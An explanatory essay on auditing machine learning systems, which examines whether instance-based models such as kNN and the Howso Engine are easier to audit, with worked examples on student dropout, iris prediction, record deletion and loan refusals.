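# Auditing machine learning systems, and whether models that reason from stored examples are easier to audit

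## What an audit of a learned model has to establish

An audit of a machine learning system checks the system against a stated standard, such as a law, a company's own policy or a technical specification, and is done by someone able to report a failure. The system may rank job applicants, recognise faces or answer questions in plain language. A training procedure derives its decision rule from data, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand. In a large neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, the rule is a mass of numbers that no person can read. Inspecting the code, a normal part of checking software, therefore reveals little about how the system will decide.

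Instance-based models keep their training records and decide a new case from the most similar ones, so an auditor can identify the records behind a decision. Some researchers and companies favour these models for this reason and consider them inherently auditable, but a good deal of an audit involves work other than identifying records.

### Audit and auditability

The engineers' association IEEE defines a software audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans or similar criteria. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from that definition. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that typically measures compliance with standards fixed in advance. The standard needs to be fixed first because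 auditors cannot judge, for example, whether a model is fair until someone has said which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is too large.

Verma and colleagues define auditability as the ability of someone independent to check, at any stage of a system's life, whether it meets the legal, technical and ethical standards set for it. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide auditability "end-to-end", so that someone can trace and inspect decisions and changes from the first requirements to the effects in operation. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as the auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts (documents, logs, model files) that answer concrete questions. Under this definition, a system can be auditable for one question but not for another. For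 example, an auditor may be able to learn from a log which software libraries a medical study used, but not whether the study's model was any good. Taken together, these sources describe auditability as the properties of a system, its records and its access rules that let an audit reach a reliable answer.

Auditing a model is different from explaining its decisions, though people often confuse the two. An explanation makes a decision understandable to a person, and an audit can sometimes do without one. For example, a tester can send ten thousand applications to an opaque model and count the rejections by sex. This gives firm evidence of whether the model rejects one sex more often, even if the tester understands none of its parameters.

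The developer's own testing also differs from an audit. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. The plant passes every test of its output because nobody set a standard for pollution. Similarly, a model can meet its accuracy targets and still break its developer's published commitments.

A company's own staff can still audit a system, and Raji and colleagues designed a framework for doing so before launch. It has five stages, which they illustrate with two invented examples. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In scoping, the auditors write down the product's purpose and whom it might harm. In mapping, they find out who built each part and list the ways the product could fail, a technique taken from aerospace engineering. The booth could exclude people with autism, or people whose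 culture treats smiling for a photograph differently. In artifact collection, the auditors obtain a description of the training photographs, in which 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. In testing, they find that the booth performs worse for some groups that the photographs underrepresent. In reflection, auditors and engineers agree on a remedy, such as retraining on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off by default. In the other example, a screening tool for child abuse, the company may cancel the project after the audit.

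Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that the audit can turn into reputation management. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely disclose internal audit results to outsiders.

Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Audits for Trust*, propose a way to assess a system's auditability. The system needs claims specific enough to check, evidence about them (documentation, logs, or raw sources such as code and data) and a way to validate them, such as an interface through which an auditor can run tests. They tried this on Moodle, a widely used open-source learning platform with a feature that predicts which students will drop out of a course. From the documentation and related papers they drew seven claims, including that the predictions are good enough for practical use, that the feature reduces dropout, and that it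 works equally well for learners regardless of where they live or how much money they have. Although anyone can read Moodle's code, an auditor could effectively check only three of the seven, because there was no public test data and the documentation had too little information about the reasons for the design choices. One of the checkable claims, that Moodle marks the predictions as the work of an AI, turned out to be false, but this counts in favor of the system's auditability because the evidence was good enough to reject the claim.

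### Stored records and trained weights

The simplest instance-based model is k-nearest neighbours, or kNN. It involves hardly any training because the system just stores the records. When a new case arrives, the system uses a distance function, which measures how similar two records are, to find the k stored records closest to the new case. Those records then vote on the outcome. With k = 5, three votes are enough to decide it.

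Take an invented course with seven past students. A new student logs in 4 times a week and has handed in 60% of the assignments. A common choice of distance is the straight-line one:

d = √((difference in logins)² + (difference in assignments)²)

The table gives this distance twice, first with assignments in percentage points and then in tenths, so that 60% counts as 6.

| Past student | Logins per week | Assignments handed in | Outcome | Distance (percentage points) | Distance (tenths) |
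|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 62% | dropped out | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 57% | finished | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 64% | finished | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 1 | 56% | dropped out | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 9 | 61% | dropped out | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| F | 5 | 50% | finished | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| G | 4 | 72% | finished | 12.0 | 1.2 |

In percentage points, the five nearest students are A to E, and the prediction is dropout by three votes to two. In tenths, the five nearest are A, B, C, F and G, and the prediction is that the student will finish, by four votes to one. The prediction changes with the unit, although nothing about any student has changed. An auditor who sees the five names knows exactly how the vote was decided, but still has to find out who chose the distance function and why.

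The model makes one check, the deletion test, very easy to run. The auditor removes the records that supposedly produced an output, then looks at the table once more to see whether the output changes. If the auditor deletes student A under the first distance, F moves into the top five and the vote becomes three to two for finishing.

A neural network keeps no such table. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) describes it as layers of simple, densely connected processing elements with millions of parameters, though the largest current models have vastly more. Most of these parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one element acts on another. During training, the network processes a batch of records, and a procedure compares its outputs with the right answers and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer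 can discard the records, since the network decides from the weights alone. Each record's influence is spread across many weights and mixed with that of many other records, so an exact deletion test requires training the network again without the records in question.

Each layer of the network turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs that the network handles alike tend to get similar embeddings. This allows a hybrid method that runs kNN on the embeddings instead of on logins and assignments. The neighbours are still named records, but the neural network now determines which records count as near.

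### Seven questions along the path of a model

Moodle's dropout predictor illustrates the process clearly because each university has to repeat it. Moodle ships the model untrained. The university trains it on records of finished courses, can run a built-in evaluation, and turns on the warnings for teachers. It may later retrain the model on newer courses. Together, these steps raise seven questions, and each step raises some that the others don't answer.

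| Audit question | What it asks | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is the audited model the one in use? | A record tying the deployed model to the audited one, or a statistical comparison of their outputs |
| Data provenance | What data went into the model, and from where? | Sources, labels and processing steps, with the data itself for spot checks |
| Replay | Can someone reproduce a past decision? | The logged input, model version and settings, and a rerun that gives the same output |
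| Attribution | Which records and features produced a decision? | Deletion tests on records; controlled changes to features |
| Behaviour across the population | How accurate is the model, and for whom? | Error rates and decision rates by group, on representative cases |
| Hidden behaviour | What does the model do that nobody thought to test? | Searches beyond the developer's tests, including inspection of the model's internals |
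| Correction | Can someone fix a defect and check the fix? | The changed model, and a rerun of both the failed test and the ones it had passed |

An audit starts with data provenance. The Australian standard has agencies check data quality, how they evaluated the data for bias, and their controls against poisoning, the deliberate insertion of harmful records. Documentation may not be enough. An analysis of Moodle's source code found a 500-megabyte limit on training data that the documentation never mentions. Even a perfect inventory of the data does not establish how the model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings, and that these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The data determine more of a kNN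 model's behaviour, but not all of it, as the two distance columns above show.

Attribution covers both records and features, and a system may supply only one. Moodle highlights the indicators that most influenced a prediction but doesn't identify any past students. kNN identifies the past students it used, without showing how much weight its distance function gives each feature. In both cases, the auditor needs a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output and isn't merely plausible. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations are often unreliable when the people producing them can see only a model's inputs and outputs.

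An audit has to measure a model's results across the population, because every refusal can have a traceable reason while the model still errs twice as often for one group as for another. An outside audit of facial analysis systems, cited by Raji and colleagues, found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. For automated hiring tools, New York City requires the auditor to compute each group's selection rate and compare the rates across sex and race or ethnicity. Cen and Alur note that the rules bar auditors from inferring an applicant's sex or race, so anyone who doesn't report one of these is left out of the corresponding analysis. Data with demographic details was also lacking at Moodle, so the claim of equal performance failed there.

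Hidden behaviour is the hardest of the seven, and probably no evidence can ever rule it out. The space of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively, as Berghoff and colleagues observe, so someone has to choose which inputs to test. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) separates tests of compliance with the developer's specification from custom tests, which auditors devise because the specification may be incomplete. Audits that use custom tests may not be comparable with each other, and the tests can still miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger in the input sets off. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that tests on inputs and outputs do not find reliably.

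Once a model is in service, an audit has to establish that it is the same model that was tested. The two can easily differ. Moodle's evaluation mode, for example, trains a new model on some of the finished courses, tests it on the rest, returns a couple of summary figures and does not keep the model. The score therefore describes a related model, not the one teachers will use.

With commercial language models the customer usually cannot see what runs behind the interface at all. The provider may, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out, substitute a smaller model from the same family, a version with coarser numerical precision, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and scores the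 similarity of any two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic is

(average similarity within the copy's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, the result should lie near zero. With about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models. Gao and colleagues then ran it on nine commercial providers of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints across four versions of Llama, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each check cost less than a dollar.

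Unofficial resellers look worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 45.83% failed to match the fingerprint of the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint pointing to another model is evidence of a swap but not proof, and that it is not evidence of intent. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises tests of this kind for comparing a service with the claimed model in a single reference configuration, so that an honest provider who changes the deployment appears to be cheating.

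Replaying a decision requires records from the moment it was made. The Australian standard suggests logging the system version and every modification, including who made it, on what authority and for what reason. Its separate reproducibility criterion is weaker than replay, because it requires only similar performance from the same dataset, and two models with equal scores can still disagree about a given student. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the log must also include the settings that control this random choice. In kNN, the stored records are the model, and adding or deleting any record may change the next vote, so an auditor replaying last March's decision needs the database as it stood in March.

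Correction is the last step of an audit, and it means repeating some of the earlier ones. Raji and colleagues want each audit to end in a plan for reducing the risks it found, and they note that engineers will immediately ask how close to equal performance is close enough. They also cite a known problem with learned models, called "Change Anything Change Everything", which is that nobody can improve one behaviour in isolation because training mixes all the data together. A fix therefore requires repeating the tests the model had already passed. In kNN the repair is more local, but student A also votes on other students, so deleting A may flip some of those decisions too.

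### What depends on the auditor

Several conditions of a sound audit have little to do with the type of model. One is the audit's standard, which includes who must prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and rejects it only if the observed decisions would be very unlikely if it were true. With only forty applicants, hardly any pattern is unlikely enough, so a biased tool is likely to pass. If the auditor instead presumes that the tool discriminates, the company must prove that it doesn't, and data on the same forty applicants will probably not be enough.

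Auditors differ in how independent they are of the company they audit. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors the company hires, and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators or journalists. Auditors whom the company pays have a reason to be lenient. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, and terms of engagement that keep companies from choosing an auditor because it will be lenient.

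Access decides which of the seven questions an auditor can even attempt. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- White-box access opens the weights and the internal activations, and lets the auditor train the model further.
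- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings: training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results.

The terms for access are used in different ways, so readers learn little about an auditor's access from the label "grey-box" alone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), for example, counts the training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for the access of a firm that rents a model and holds its logs and prompts but not its weights.

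Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs, though less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum. It yields evidence about the model under audit itself, protects trade secrets, and lets one procedure serve many systems; they compare it to crash-testing a car. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that such tests reveal only the failures someone thought to test for. But Cen and Alur also say that black-box access is not always enough, and the two papers differ mainly over how much weight to give to secrecy and cost. Access matters for instance-based models too. If the company keeps its stored records to itself, an outsider can trace a kNN decision no better than a neural network's.

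The remaining limits on an audit are data and computing power. Auditors of Moodle had open code but no students to test it on. Running deletion tests on a large neural network requires training it repeatedly, and few people outside the big developers have the computing power to do that.

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these conditions into four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced AI companies. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months with black-box access to several versions of a system. They accept most of what the company says, including that the model they examine is the one it deploys. The second level takes months and gives auditors access to some of the internals, and from this level up they verify that the two models are the same. The third involves white-box access over several years, and the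 fourth involves continuous checks that would catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, but thought they might become so in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

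## The Howso Engine and the argument that stored records make a model auditable

The software company Howso sells an instance-based model, the Howso Engine, as an alternative to neural networks for people who have to explain or audit decisions. The engine is derived from kNN and works on tables of data, such as loan files or sensor readings. Howso's researchers have published their argument for the approach and the engine's mathematics, and the code is open, so outsiders can check how well the product supports the argument.

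### The argument and its critics

Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, reason roughly as follows:

1. In kNN the data are the model. The only additions are a distance function and any weights or corrections that someone applies to the records.
2. The records close enough to a new case to affect the result are therefore the cause of the decision, and the system can list them.
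3. Editing or removing those records would have had a direct effect on the decision.

If all of this holds, an auditor can find out which records produced a decision, on the day or years later, and correct them if they are wrong. The authors worked for Diveplane, as Howso was then called, and in a footnote they invite readers interested in the technology to contact the firm. Because they had a commercial reason to find the argument convincing, each step is worth checking.

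Howso has since made this argument to American lawmakers, using a house loan as its example. The engine looks up the ten past applicants most similar to the new one. If the bank approved all ten, the answer is clear, and the bank can cite the ten files as its reason. If it approved six and refused four, the system can return "uncertain" along with the files. The company accepts opaque models for customer-service chatbots, but it wants the law to require attribution to training data for credit, parole, medical treatment and college admissions. The example assumes that the bank decided the earlier applications well. If its loan officers used to turn down too many women, the engine will repeat that bias, even though it accurately lists the past cases behind each refusal.

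In a 2019 article on high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a wider case for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She argued that any explanation added afterwards to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also rejected the common belief that understandable models have to be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. For example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

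Rudin's rules and Howso's records are understandable in different senses, though. An auditor can read three rules and know how they treat everyone, which nobody can do with a hundred thousand stored records. With kNN, an auditor can follow only one decision at a time, so they still have to test the model to measure its behaviour across the population.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Often there are other ways to achieve those goals, such as counting an opaque model's rejections by sex to check for discrimination. Krishnan's argument has less force when the problem is a mistake in the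 data. If a clerk left a zero off an applicant's income, someone has to find that record, and a table of rejection rates won't lead them to it. The Howso Engine should therefore be judged by what an auditor can do with the records it identifies, which depends on how it selects them.

### How the engine weighs a record

Recorded values are rarely exact, and plain kNN ignores this. Hazard and colleagues gave the example in 2019 of two readings, both 100 ± 10. Subtracting one from the other gives a distance of 0, yet the true values behind them probably differ. If each true value follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1, and its average size is

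2 × 10 / √π ≈ 11.3.

The 2019 engine used this expected distance instead of plain subtraction because it multiplied the differences in all the features together. Multiplying avoids the need to choose a common scale for the features, since changing a feature's unit multiplies every distance by the same amount. But with plain subtraction, a single exact match would have made the whole product zero, however much two records differed in everything else, whereas an expected distance is never quite zero.

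The current version adds instead of multiplying. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025), Hazard, Resnick and colleagues build it on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. An event that is certain has a surprisal of 0, and less likely events have higher surprisals. Surprisal is measured in nats, and a surprisal of *I* nats corresponds to a probability of e^(−*I*). The engine computes how surprising it would be if one record could stand in for another.

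To do this it first estimates a deviation δ for each feature, which is roughly the difference within which two values are interchangeable. For human height that might be a centimetre, given posture and shoe soles. The surprisal of using the value *y* in place of *x* is then

*I* = [ |*x* − *y*| + ½ e^(−|*x* − *y*|/δ) × (3δ + |*x* − *y*|) ] / δ − 1.5.

The part in square brackets is again an expected distance, but for a curve with a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. For two identical values it equals 1.5 δ, which the final subtraction removes. In the current engine, two readings of 100 therefore have a surprisal of 0 and are no longer 11.3 apart. Differences within the noise add little surprisal. With δ = 10, a difference of 10 adds 0.24 nats and a difference of 30 adds 1.65, about seven times as much.

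The engine multiplies each feature's surprisal by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how informative the feature is about the outcome, then adds up the results. A record with a total of *I* nats gets the weight e^(−*I*). The engine predicts a numerical outcome by taking the weighted average over the influential records, and a categorical outcome by picking the category with the most total weight. By default, it adds records until the next one would contribute too little, rather than using a fixed number *k*.

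Hazard and colleagues work through one prediction by hand, for a flower from the classic iris dataset. The flower's petals are 2.4 cm long and 1.0 cm wide, and the engine has to name the species. The closest stored record, number 64, is a versicolor iris:

| | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (cm) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | |
| Surprisal (nats) | 1.99 | 0.90 | 15.64 | 6.49 | |
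| After weighting by feature | 0.51 | 0.21 | 4.00 | 1.66 | 6.37 |

The total of 6.37 nats gives a weight of e^(−6.37), or 0.0017. The weights of all twelve influential records add up to 0.0065, so record 64 has 26% of the influence. Ten of the twelve are versicolor and two are setosa, and the engine predicts versicolor at 96.1%.

A person can follow every step with a pocket calculator, which is impractical for a neural network. The arithmetic also shows that the 96.1% is based on poor matches. Before the last step, even the best record had a probability of under 0.2% of being a good substitute for the flower, because nothing in the data has petals of that length. The setosa neighbours have petals of about 1.5 cm, and most of the versicolor ones have petals of 3.5 cm or more. The last step divides by the total, which turns twelve poor matches into a confident answer. The paper acknowledges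 that these probabilities are often small and argues that the records are still the best evidence available. That is fair, but an auditor should ask for the weights before the division as well as after it.

### What comes back with a prediction

On request, the engine returns the influential records with their weights, an estimate of the prediction's error and the contribution of each feature. It can also return boundary values, which show the smallest change in a single feature that would have changed the outcome. Another measure, conviction, is the expected surprisal divided by the observed surprisal, so a record with a conviction of 0.5 is twice as surprising as expected. In 2019 Hazard and colleagues suggested holding decisions with very low conviction for human review. This check would be a natural safeguard for a case like the iris flower, which resembles nothing in the table.

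Howso describes its models as debuggable, auditable and editable, and gives the words narrow meanings. "Debuggable" means that a user can find the training records behind each prediction. "Auditable" means that the model keeps a log of when users add, edit or remove data. "Editable" means that users can change or delete records without retraining. These properties bear on two of the seven audit questions, attribution and correction, and on parts of two others, data provenance and replay. A replay needs the same random choices as well as the log, because the search breaks ties between equally distant records at random. Otherwise, two reruns can return different records in last place. None of the three properties would show whether the model errs more often for one group, or whether the audited copy is the one in service.

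The company goes further and says that users can tell from the feature contributions whether a prohibited feature such as race or gender influenced a decision. Hazard and colleagues proposed in 2019 that users could then remove the feature or reduce its weight. In a relevant experiment in the 2025 paper, they generated data in which feature B was a copy of feature A with a little noise, and trained both Howso and LightGBM, a popular conventional method, on it. They measured importance in LightGBM with SHAP, which credits a feature with the average change in the prediction when it is added to various combinations of other features. SHAP gave B no importance. When the researchers changed the order of the columns, B became important and A dropped to zero. Howso's own measure gave credit to both.

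The paper presents this as an advantage of Howso, and for someone studying the data it is. An auditor may instead want to know which features the model in service uses. LightGBM ignored B, so SHAP's value of zero was a faithful explanation of that model. Howso's measure averages over many combinations of features, most of which the model in service does not use, and the paper describes it as measuring importance in the data rather than in a particular model.

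Pruning a feature may also leave some of its influence in place. When a user leaves a feature out of a query but keeps it in the data, the engine transfers that feature's influence to the remaining features that carry the same information. This improves predictions. But if the omitted feature is race, part of its influence may shift to postcode, and an auditor who checks only that race has no weight will miss this.

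### Deleting the records behind a decision

Whether removing the named records would really have changed a decision depends on the margin. Suppose 11 neighbours vote 8 to 3 to approve a loan. The auditor deletes two of the approvals, and the next two records in order of distance move up to replace them. Even if both are refusals, the vote is still 6 to 5 for approval. Deleting three may turn it into 5 to 6. In general, with *a* votes for the winning side and *b* against, overturning the result takes more than

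(*a* − *b*) / 2

deletions, and it may take many more if the replacements vote with the majority.

If the auditor deletes one record at a time, all eight approvals will therefore appear to have made no difference. Deleting three at a time does not distinguish them either. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, but the same three records replace them each time, so either all 56 deletions overturn the approval or none does. The eight records produced the approval together, and nothing about the model identifies any one of them as the cause. The earlier example of the seven students gave a clearer answer only because the vote there was 3 to 2.

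Howso gives records different weights, and sometimes a few records dominate. Even so, if no other records replaced the deleted ones, an auditor would have to remove the eight heaviest of the ten versicolor records before the iris prediction changed to setosa. In another example from the 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues predict how close the orbit of an asteroid called Hehe comes to the Earth's. They click on one of the influential records and find that it has about 5% of the weight, with no other record standing out. Deleting a record with 5% of the weight moves a weighted average by one nineteenth of the gap between the average and that record's value, again if nothing replaces it. So the list of records is accurate, but "the data that caused the decision" may be dozens of records with a small share each.

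A named record is still a good place to look for a mistake, and instance-based models have an advantage here. In plain kNN with a fixed distance function and a fixed *k*, deleting a row leaves exactly the model that would have existed without it. Unlike a neural network, kNN needs no retraining for this, so the auditor can immediately see the repaired decision and any other decisions the repair has changed.

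An experiment with a simulated drone shows how this can help in practice. Hazard and colleagues taught an early version of the engine to fly around obstacles by letting it learn from a person with a game controller. In sessions of five to ten minutes, the person took over whenever the drone went wrong. They could also press a button once during a flight to find and delete the most influential training record. This let them remove a bad example when, for instance, the drone kept flying in a fixed direction away from its target.

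In the full engine, deletion is not quite exact. A separate step called "analyze" estimates the deviations and the feature weights from the data as a whole, and the engine uses these estimates to decide which records are neighbours. A record therefore influences predictions both as a neighbour and through the estimates, which affect every prediction, including those for which the record is not listed as a neighbour. Deleting the record removes it as a neighbour but leaves the estimates unchanged until someone runs the analysis again. Hazard and colleagues mention the same gap for features, where their method differs from removal and retraining only in that it does not recompute the deviations and weights.

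If a company deletes one record in a hundred thousand, the difference is probably negligible. It matters more if the company has to delete every reading from a faulty sensor, or everything it bought from a fraudulent supplier. Repeating the analysis fixes the problem and is far less work than retraining a large neural network. Comparing the results before and after a deletion is complicated because the analysis works on random samples, so its results can shift slightly even when nobody deletes anything. The authors also report that on some data the results are sensitive to the starting values. Anyone who wants to show that a deletion changed nothing else has to hold the sampling and the starting values fixed.

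### What happens to records the engine merges

All of this assumes that the records are still stored, but the engine can discard some of them because searching every record takes longer as the table grows. It keeps all of the first records, typically at least a thousand. After that, it discards any new record that is predictable enough from its neighbours and divides that record's weight of 1 among them in proportion to their influence. If three neighbours have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their weights rise from 1 each to 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. If the table still grows too large, the engine applies similar criteria to the records it has already stored and by default keeps about 37% of them.

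Merging weakens the premise that the stored data are the model and that a decision can be traced to the records behind it. Suppose the discarded record belonged to Mrs Okafor, who now wants the company to delete her data. No row in the table is hers, but half of her record's weight was added to one stranger's record and the rest to two others. To remove that weight, the company needs to know how it was divided, and later merges may have depended on that division. An auditor tracing a prediction back to the people behind it has the same difficulty, because the records listed for the prediction may include one with a weight of 40, of which 39 came from people who are not on the list.

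Hazard and colleagues address this in a footnote, observing that even identical records usually have different origins and that users can track them with ordinary databases and provenance tools outside the engine. This would work if someone set up the tracking before the first merge and logged every share. But the auditor would then be relying on that outside log, and a company could keep an equally good log of a neural network's training data. An auditor couldn't determine each record's influence on a given decision from the neural network's log, and after enough merges could determine it from Howso's log only by recalculation.

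A user who cares about provenance can run the engine without merging, but it runs more slowly. On New York City's historical arrest data, about six million records with 18 features, the prediction rate fell as the table grew unless the engine merged records, which kept the rate steady. Merging also makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The paper scores classification by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesswork. On a dataset called sleep, merging removed 88% of the records and the score fell from 0.635 to 0.573. A random sample of the same size scored 0.644. Random sampling did better than merging on four of the six classification datasets, perhaps because the merging rule gives no priority to the feature that users want to predict. On regression, where the outcome is a number, merging did better on five of the eight datasets.

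Random sampling can also help an auditor, because a record left out of the sample has no influence as a neighbour on any decision, and each record in the sample represents only itself.

The published formula for using merged weights raises a record's probability to the power of its weight. Since a probability is at most 1, a record with a weight of 2 would count for less than it did with a weight of 1, although merging is meant to make it count for more. This may be an error in the paper that the software does not share. An auditor would have to check the code, which is public, to find out.

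### Accuracy, and the missing independent test

Few companies would accept instance-based models for the sake of an easier audit if they were much less accurate than the alternatives. In 2019, Hazard and colleagues compared their early engine, a version of kNN, with standard kNN and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). On 78 classification datasets, the random forest had an average accuracy of 0.79, their engine 0.78 and standard kNN 0.76. On 97 regression datasets, the random forest explained 77% of the variation on average, their engine 66% and standard kNN 53%.

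The 2025 engine has nearly closed the gap. Hazard and colleagues compared it with XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For regression, they used the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predictions rank the cases.

| | Howso, tuned for one outcome | Howso, general mode | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
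| Matthews correlation, 145 classification datasets | 0.650 | 0.599 | 0.659 | 0.651 |
| Spearman correlation, 258 regression datasets | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.916 |

The two Howso columns cover quite different modes of the engine. In the general mode, one table of records is used to predict any column from any others, and this flexibility is a large part of what the company advertises. The other mode has the better classification score. In that mode, the engine tries several distance functions, values of *k* from 3 to 144 and two ways of weighting the features, then keeps the combination that works best for one outcome. This gives an auditor more choices to examine, and someone may have to repeat the search after a large deletion.

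The averages also hide large differences between datasets. One of the 145 is a toy puzzle called parity5, in which the answer depends on whether five binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Howso scored 0.80 on it and XGBoost −0.87, which means that XGBoost was almost always wrong. Without this puzzle, XGBoost's average lead over Howso grows from 0.009 to about 0.02, which is still small. On a well-known set of German credit applications, the tuned Howso Engine scored 0.27, XGBoost 0.40 and LightGBM 0.35, but on some simulated genetic data Howso was clearly ahead of both, so a bank choosing between them should test them on its own loans.

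Howso ran all of these comparisons itself, and independent ones are hard to find. The 2025 paper cites a study in which an earlier version did best at generating synthetic data, but Hazard and another Howso researcher helped write that study. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 carefully selected datasets that its maintainers keep updating, would be the obvious place for a neutral test. The TabArena comparison in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) includes plain kNN as a classical baseline but not Howso, although anyone could add the engine because it is free to download.

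XGBoost and LightGBM are also no longer the strongest methods for tables. In the *TabArena* results, neural networks already matched or beat boosted trees. Some of the strongest were foundation models for tables, which are networks trained in advance so that users can apply them to a new table without further training. One of these, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), took the lead on the benchmark. It beat XGBoost with default settings on every small or medium-sized classification dataset and on 87% of the larger ones. Howso has shown rough parity with XGBoost, which no longer means parity with the best methods. These results also make it harder to defend Rudin's claim that understandable models give up no accuracy on tables.

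These newer models complicate the argument for stored records in another way. Their weights stay the same for a new task, and the user supplies the training records along with each new case. The network computes the prediction from both. A company that uses one has to keep its records, and it can delete a row before the next prediction without retraining, much as with kNN. But the network combines the rows across many layers and does not produce a short list of weighted neighbours. Deletion without retraining is therefore possible even in an opaque model, and Howso adds simple arithmetic between the records and the result.

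## A refused loan under American and European rules

Howso illustrates its engine with a house loan. Lending is a good test of the argument for stored records because the law already sets standards for refusing a loan. American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and American bank supervisors publish guidance on checking the models behind such decisions. The European Union treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. An auditor can check a single kNN refusal against all of these standards.

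### One applicant and two past applications

Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 a year and spends 40% of it on debt payments. The bank uses kNN with k = 1, so the nearest past application decides the outcome. Its table has two candidates:

| | Income | Debt payments | Outcome | Distance in raw units | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | $52,000 | 20% | approved | 2,000.1 | 0.40 |
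| Record B | $60,000 | 41% | refused | 10,000.0 | 0.10 |

In raw units, the distance to A is √(2,000² + 20²). The debt ratio hardly affects this distance, so A is nearest and the bank approves the loan. If the bank divides incomes by 100,000 and debt ratios by 50 points, the distance to A becomes √(0.02² + 0.40²) and the distance to B becomes √(0.10² + 0.02²). B is now nearest, so the bank refuses the loan.

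Both traces are faithful explanations. As with the seven students, the auditor also has to judge the distance function, and one way to do so is to express it as an exchange rate. In raw units, one percentage point of debt ratio counts as much as $1 of income, which no lender believes. After scaling it counts as much as $2,000. If *w* is the number of dollars per point, the two records are equally near when

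2,000² + (20*w*)² = 10,000² + *w*²,

which gives *w* ≈ 490. So the refusal depends on the bank treating a point of debt as worth more than about $490 of income. The bank can test that view on old loans by predicting each one from the others at several exchange rates and seeing which rate best predicts repayment. If every rate from $300 to $3,000 does equally well, the data do not settle this applicant's case, and whoever chose the divisors decided it.

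The divisors may come from the table. Suppose 100,000 is the range of incomes among the stored records. If the bank adds a customer who earns about a million dollars, the divisor becomes roughly 1,000,000, and a point of debt counts as much as $20,000 of income. The new record changes every distance in the bank's table, even though it is nobody's neighbour and will appear in no trace.

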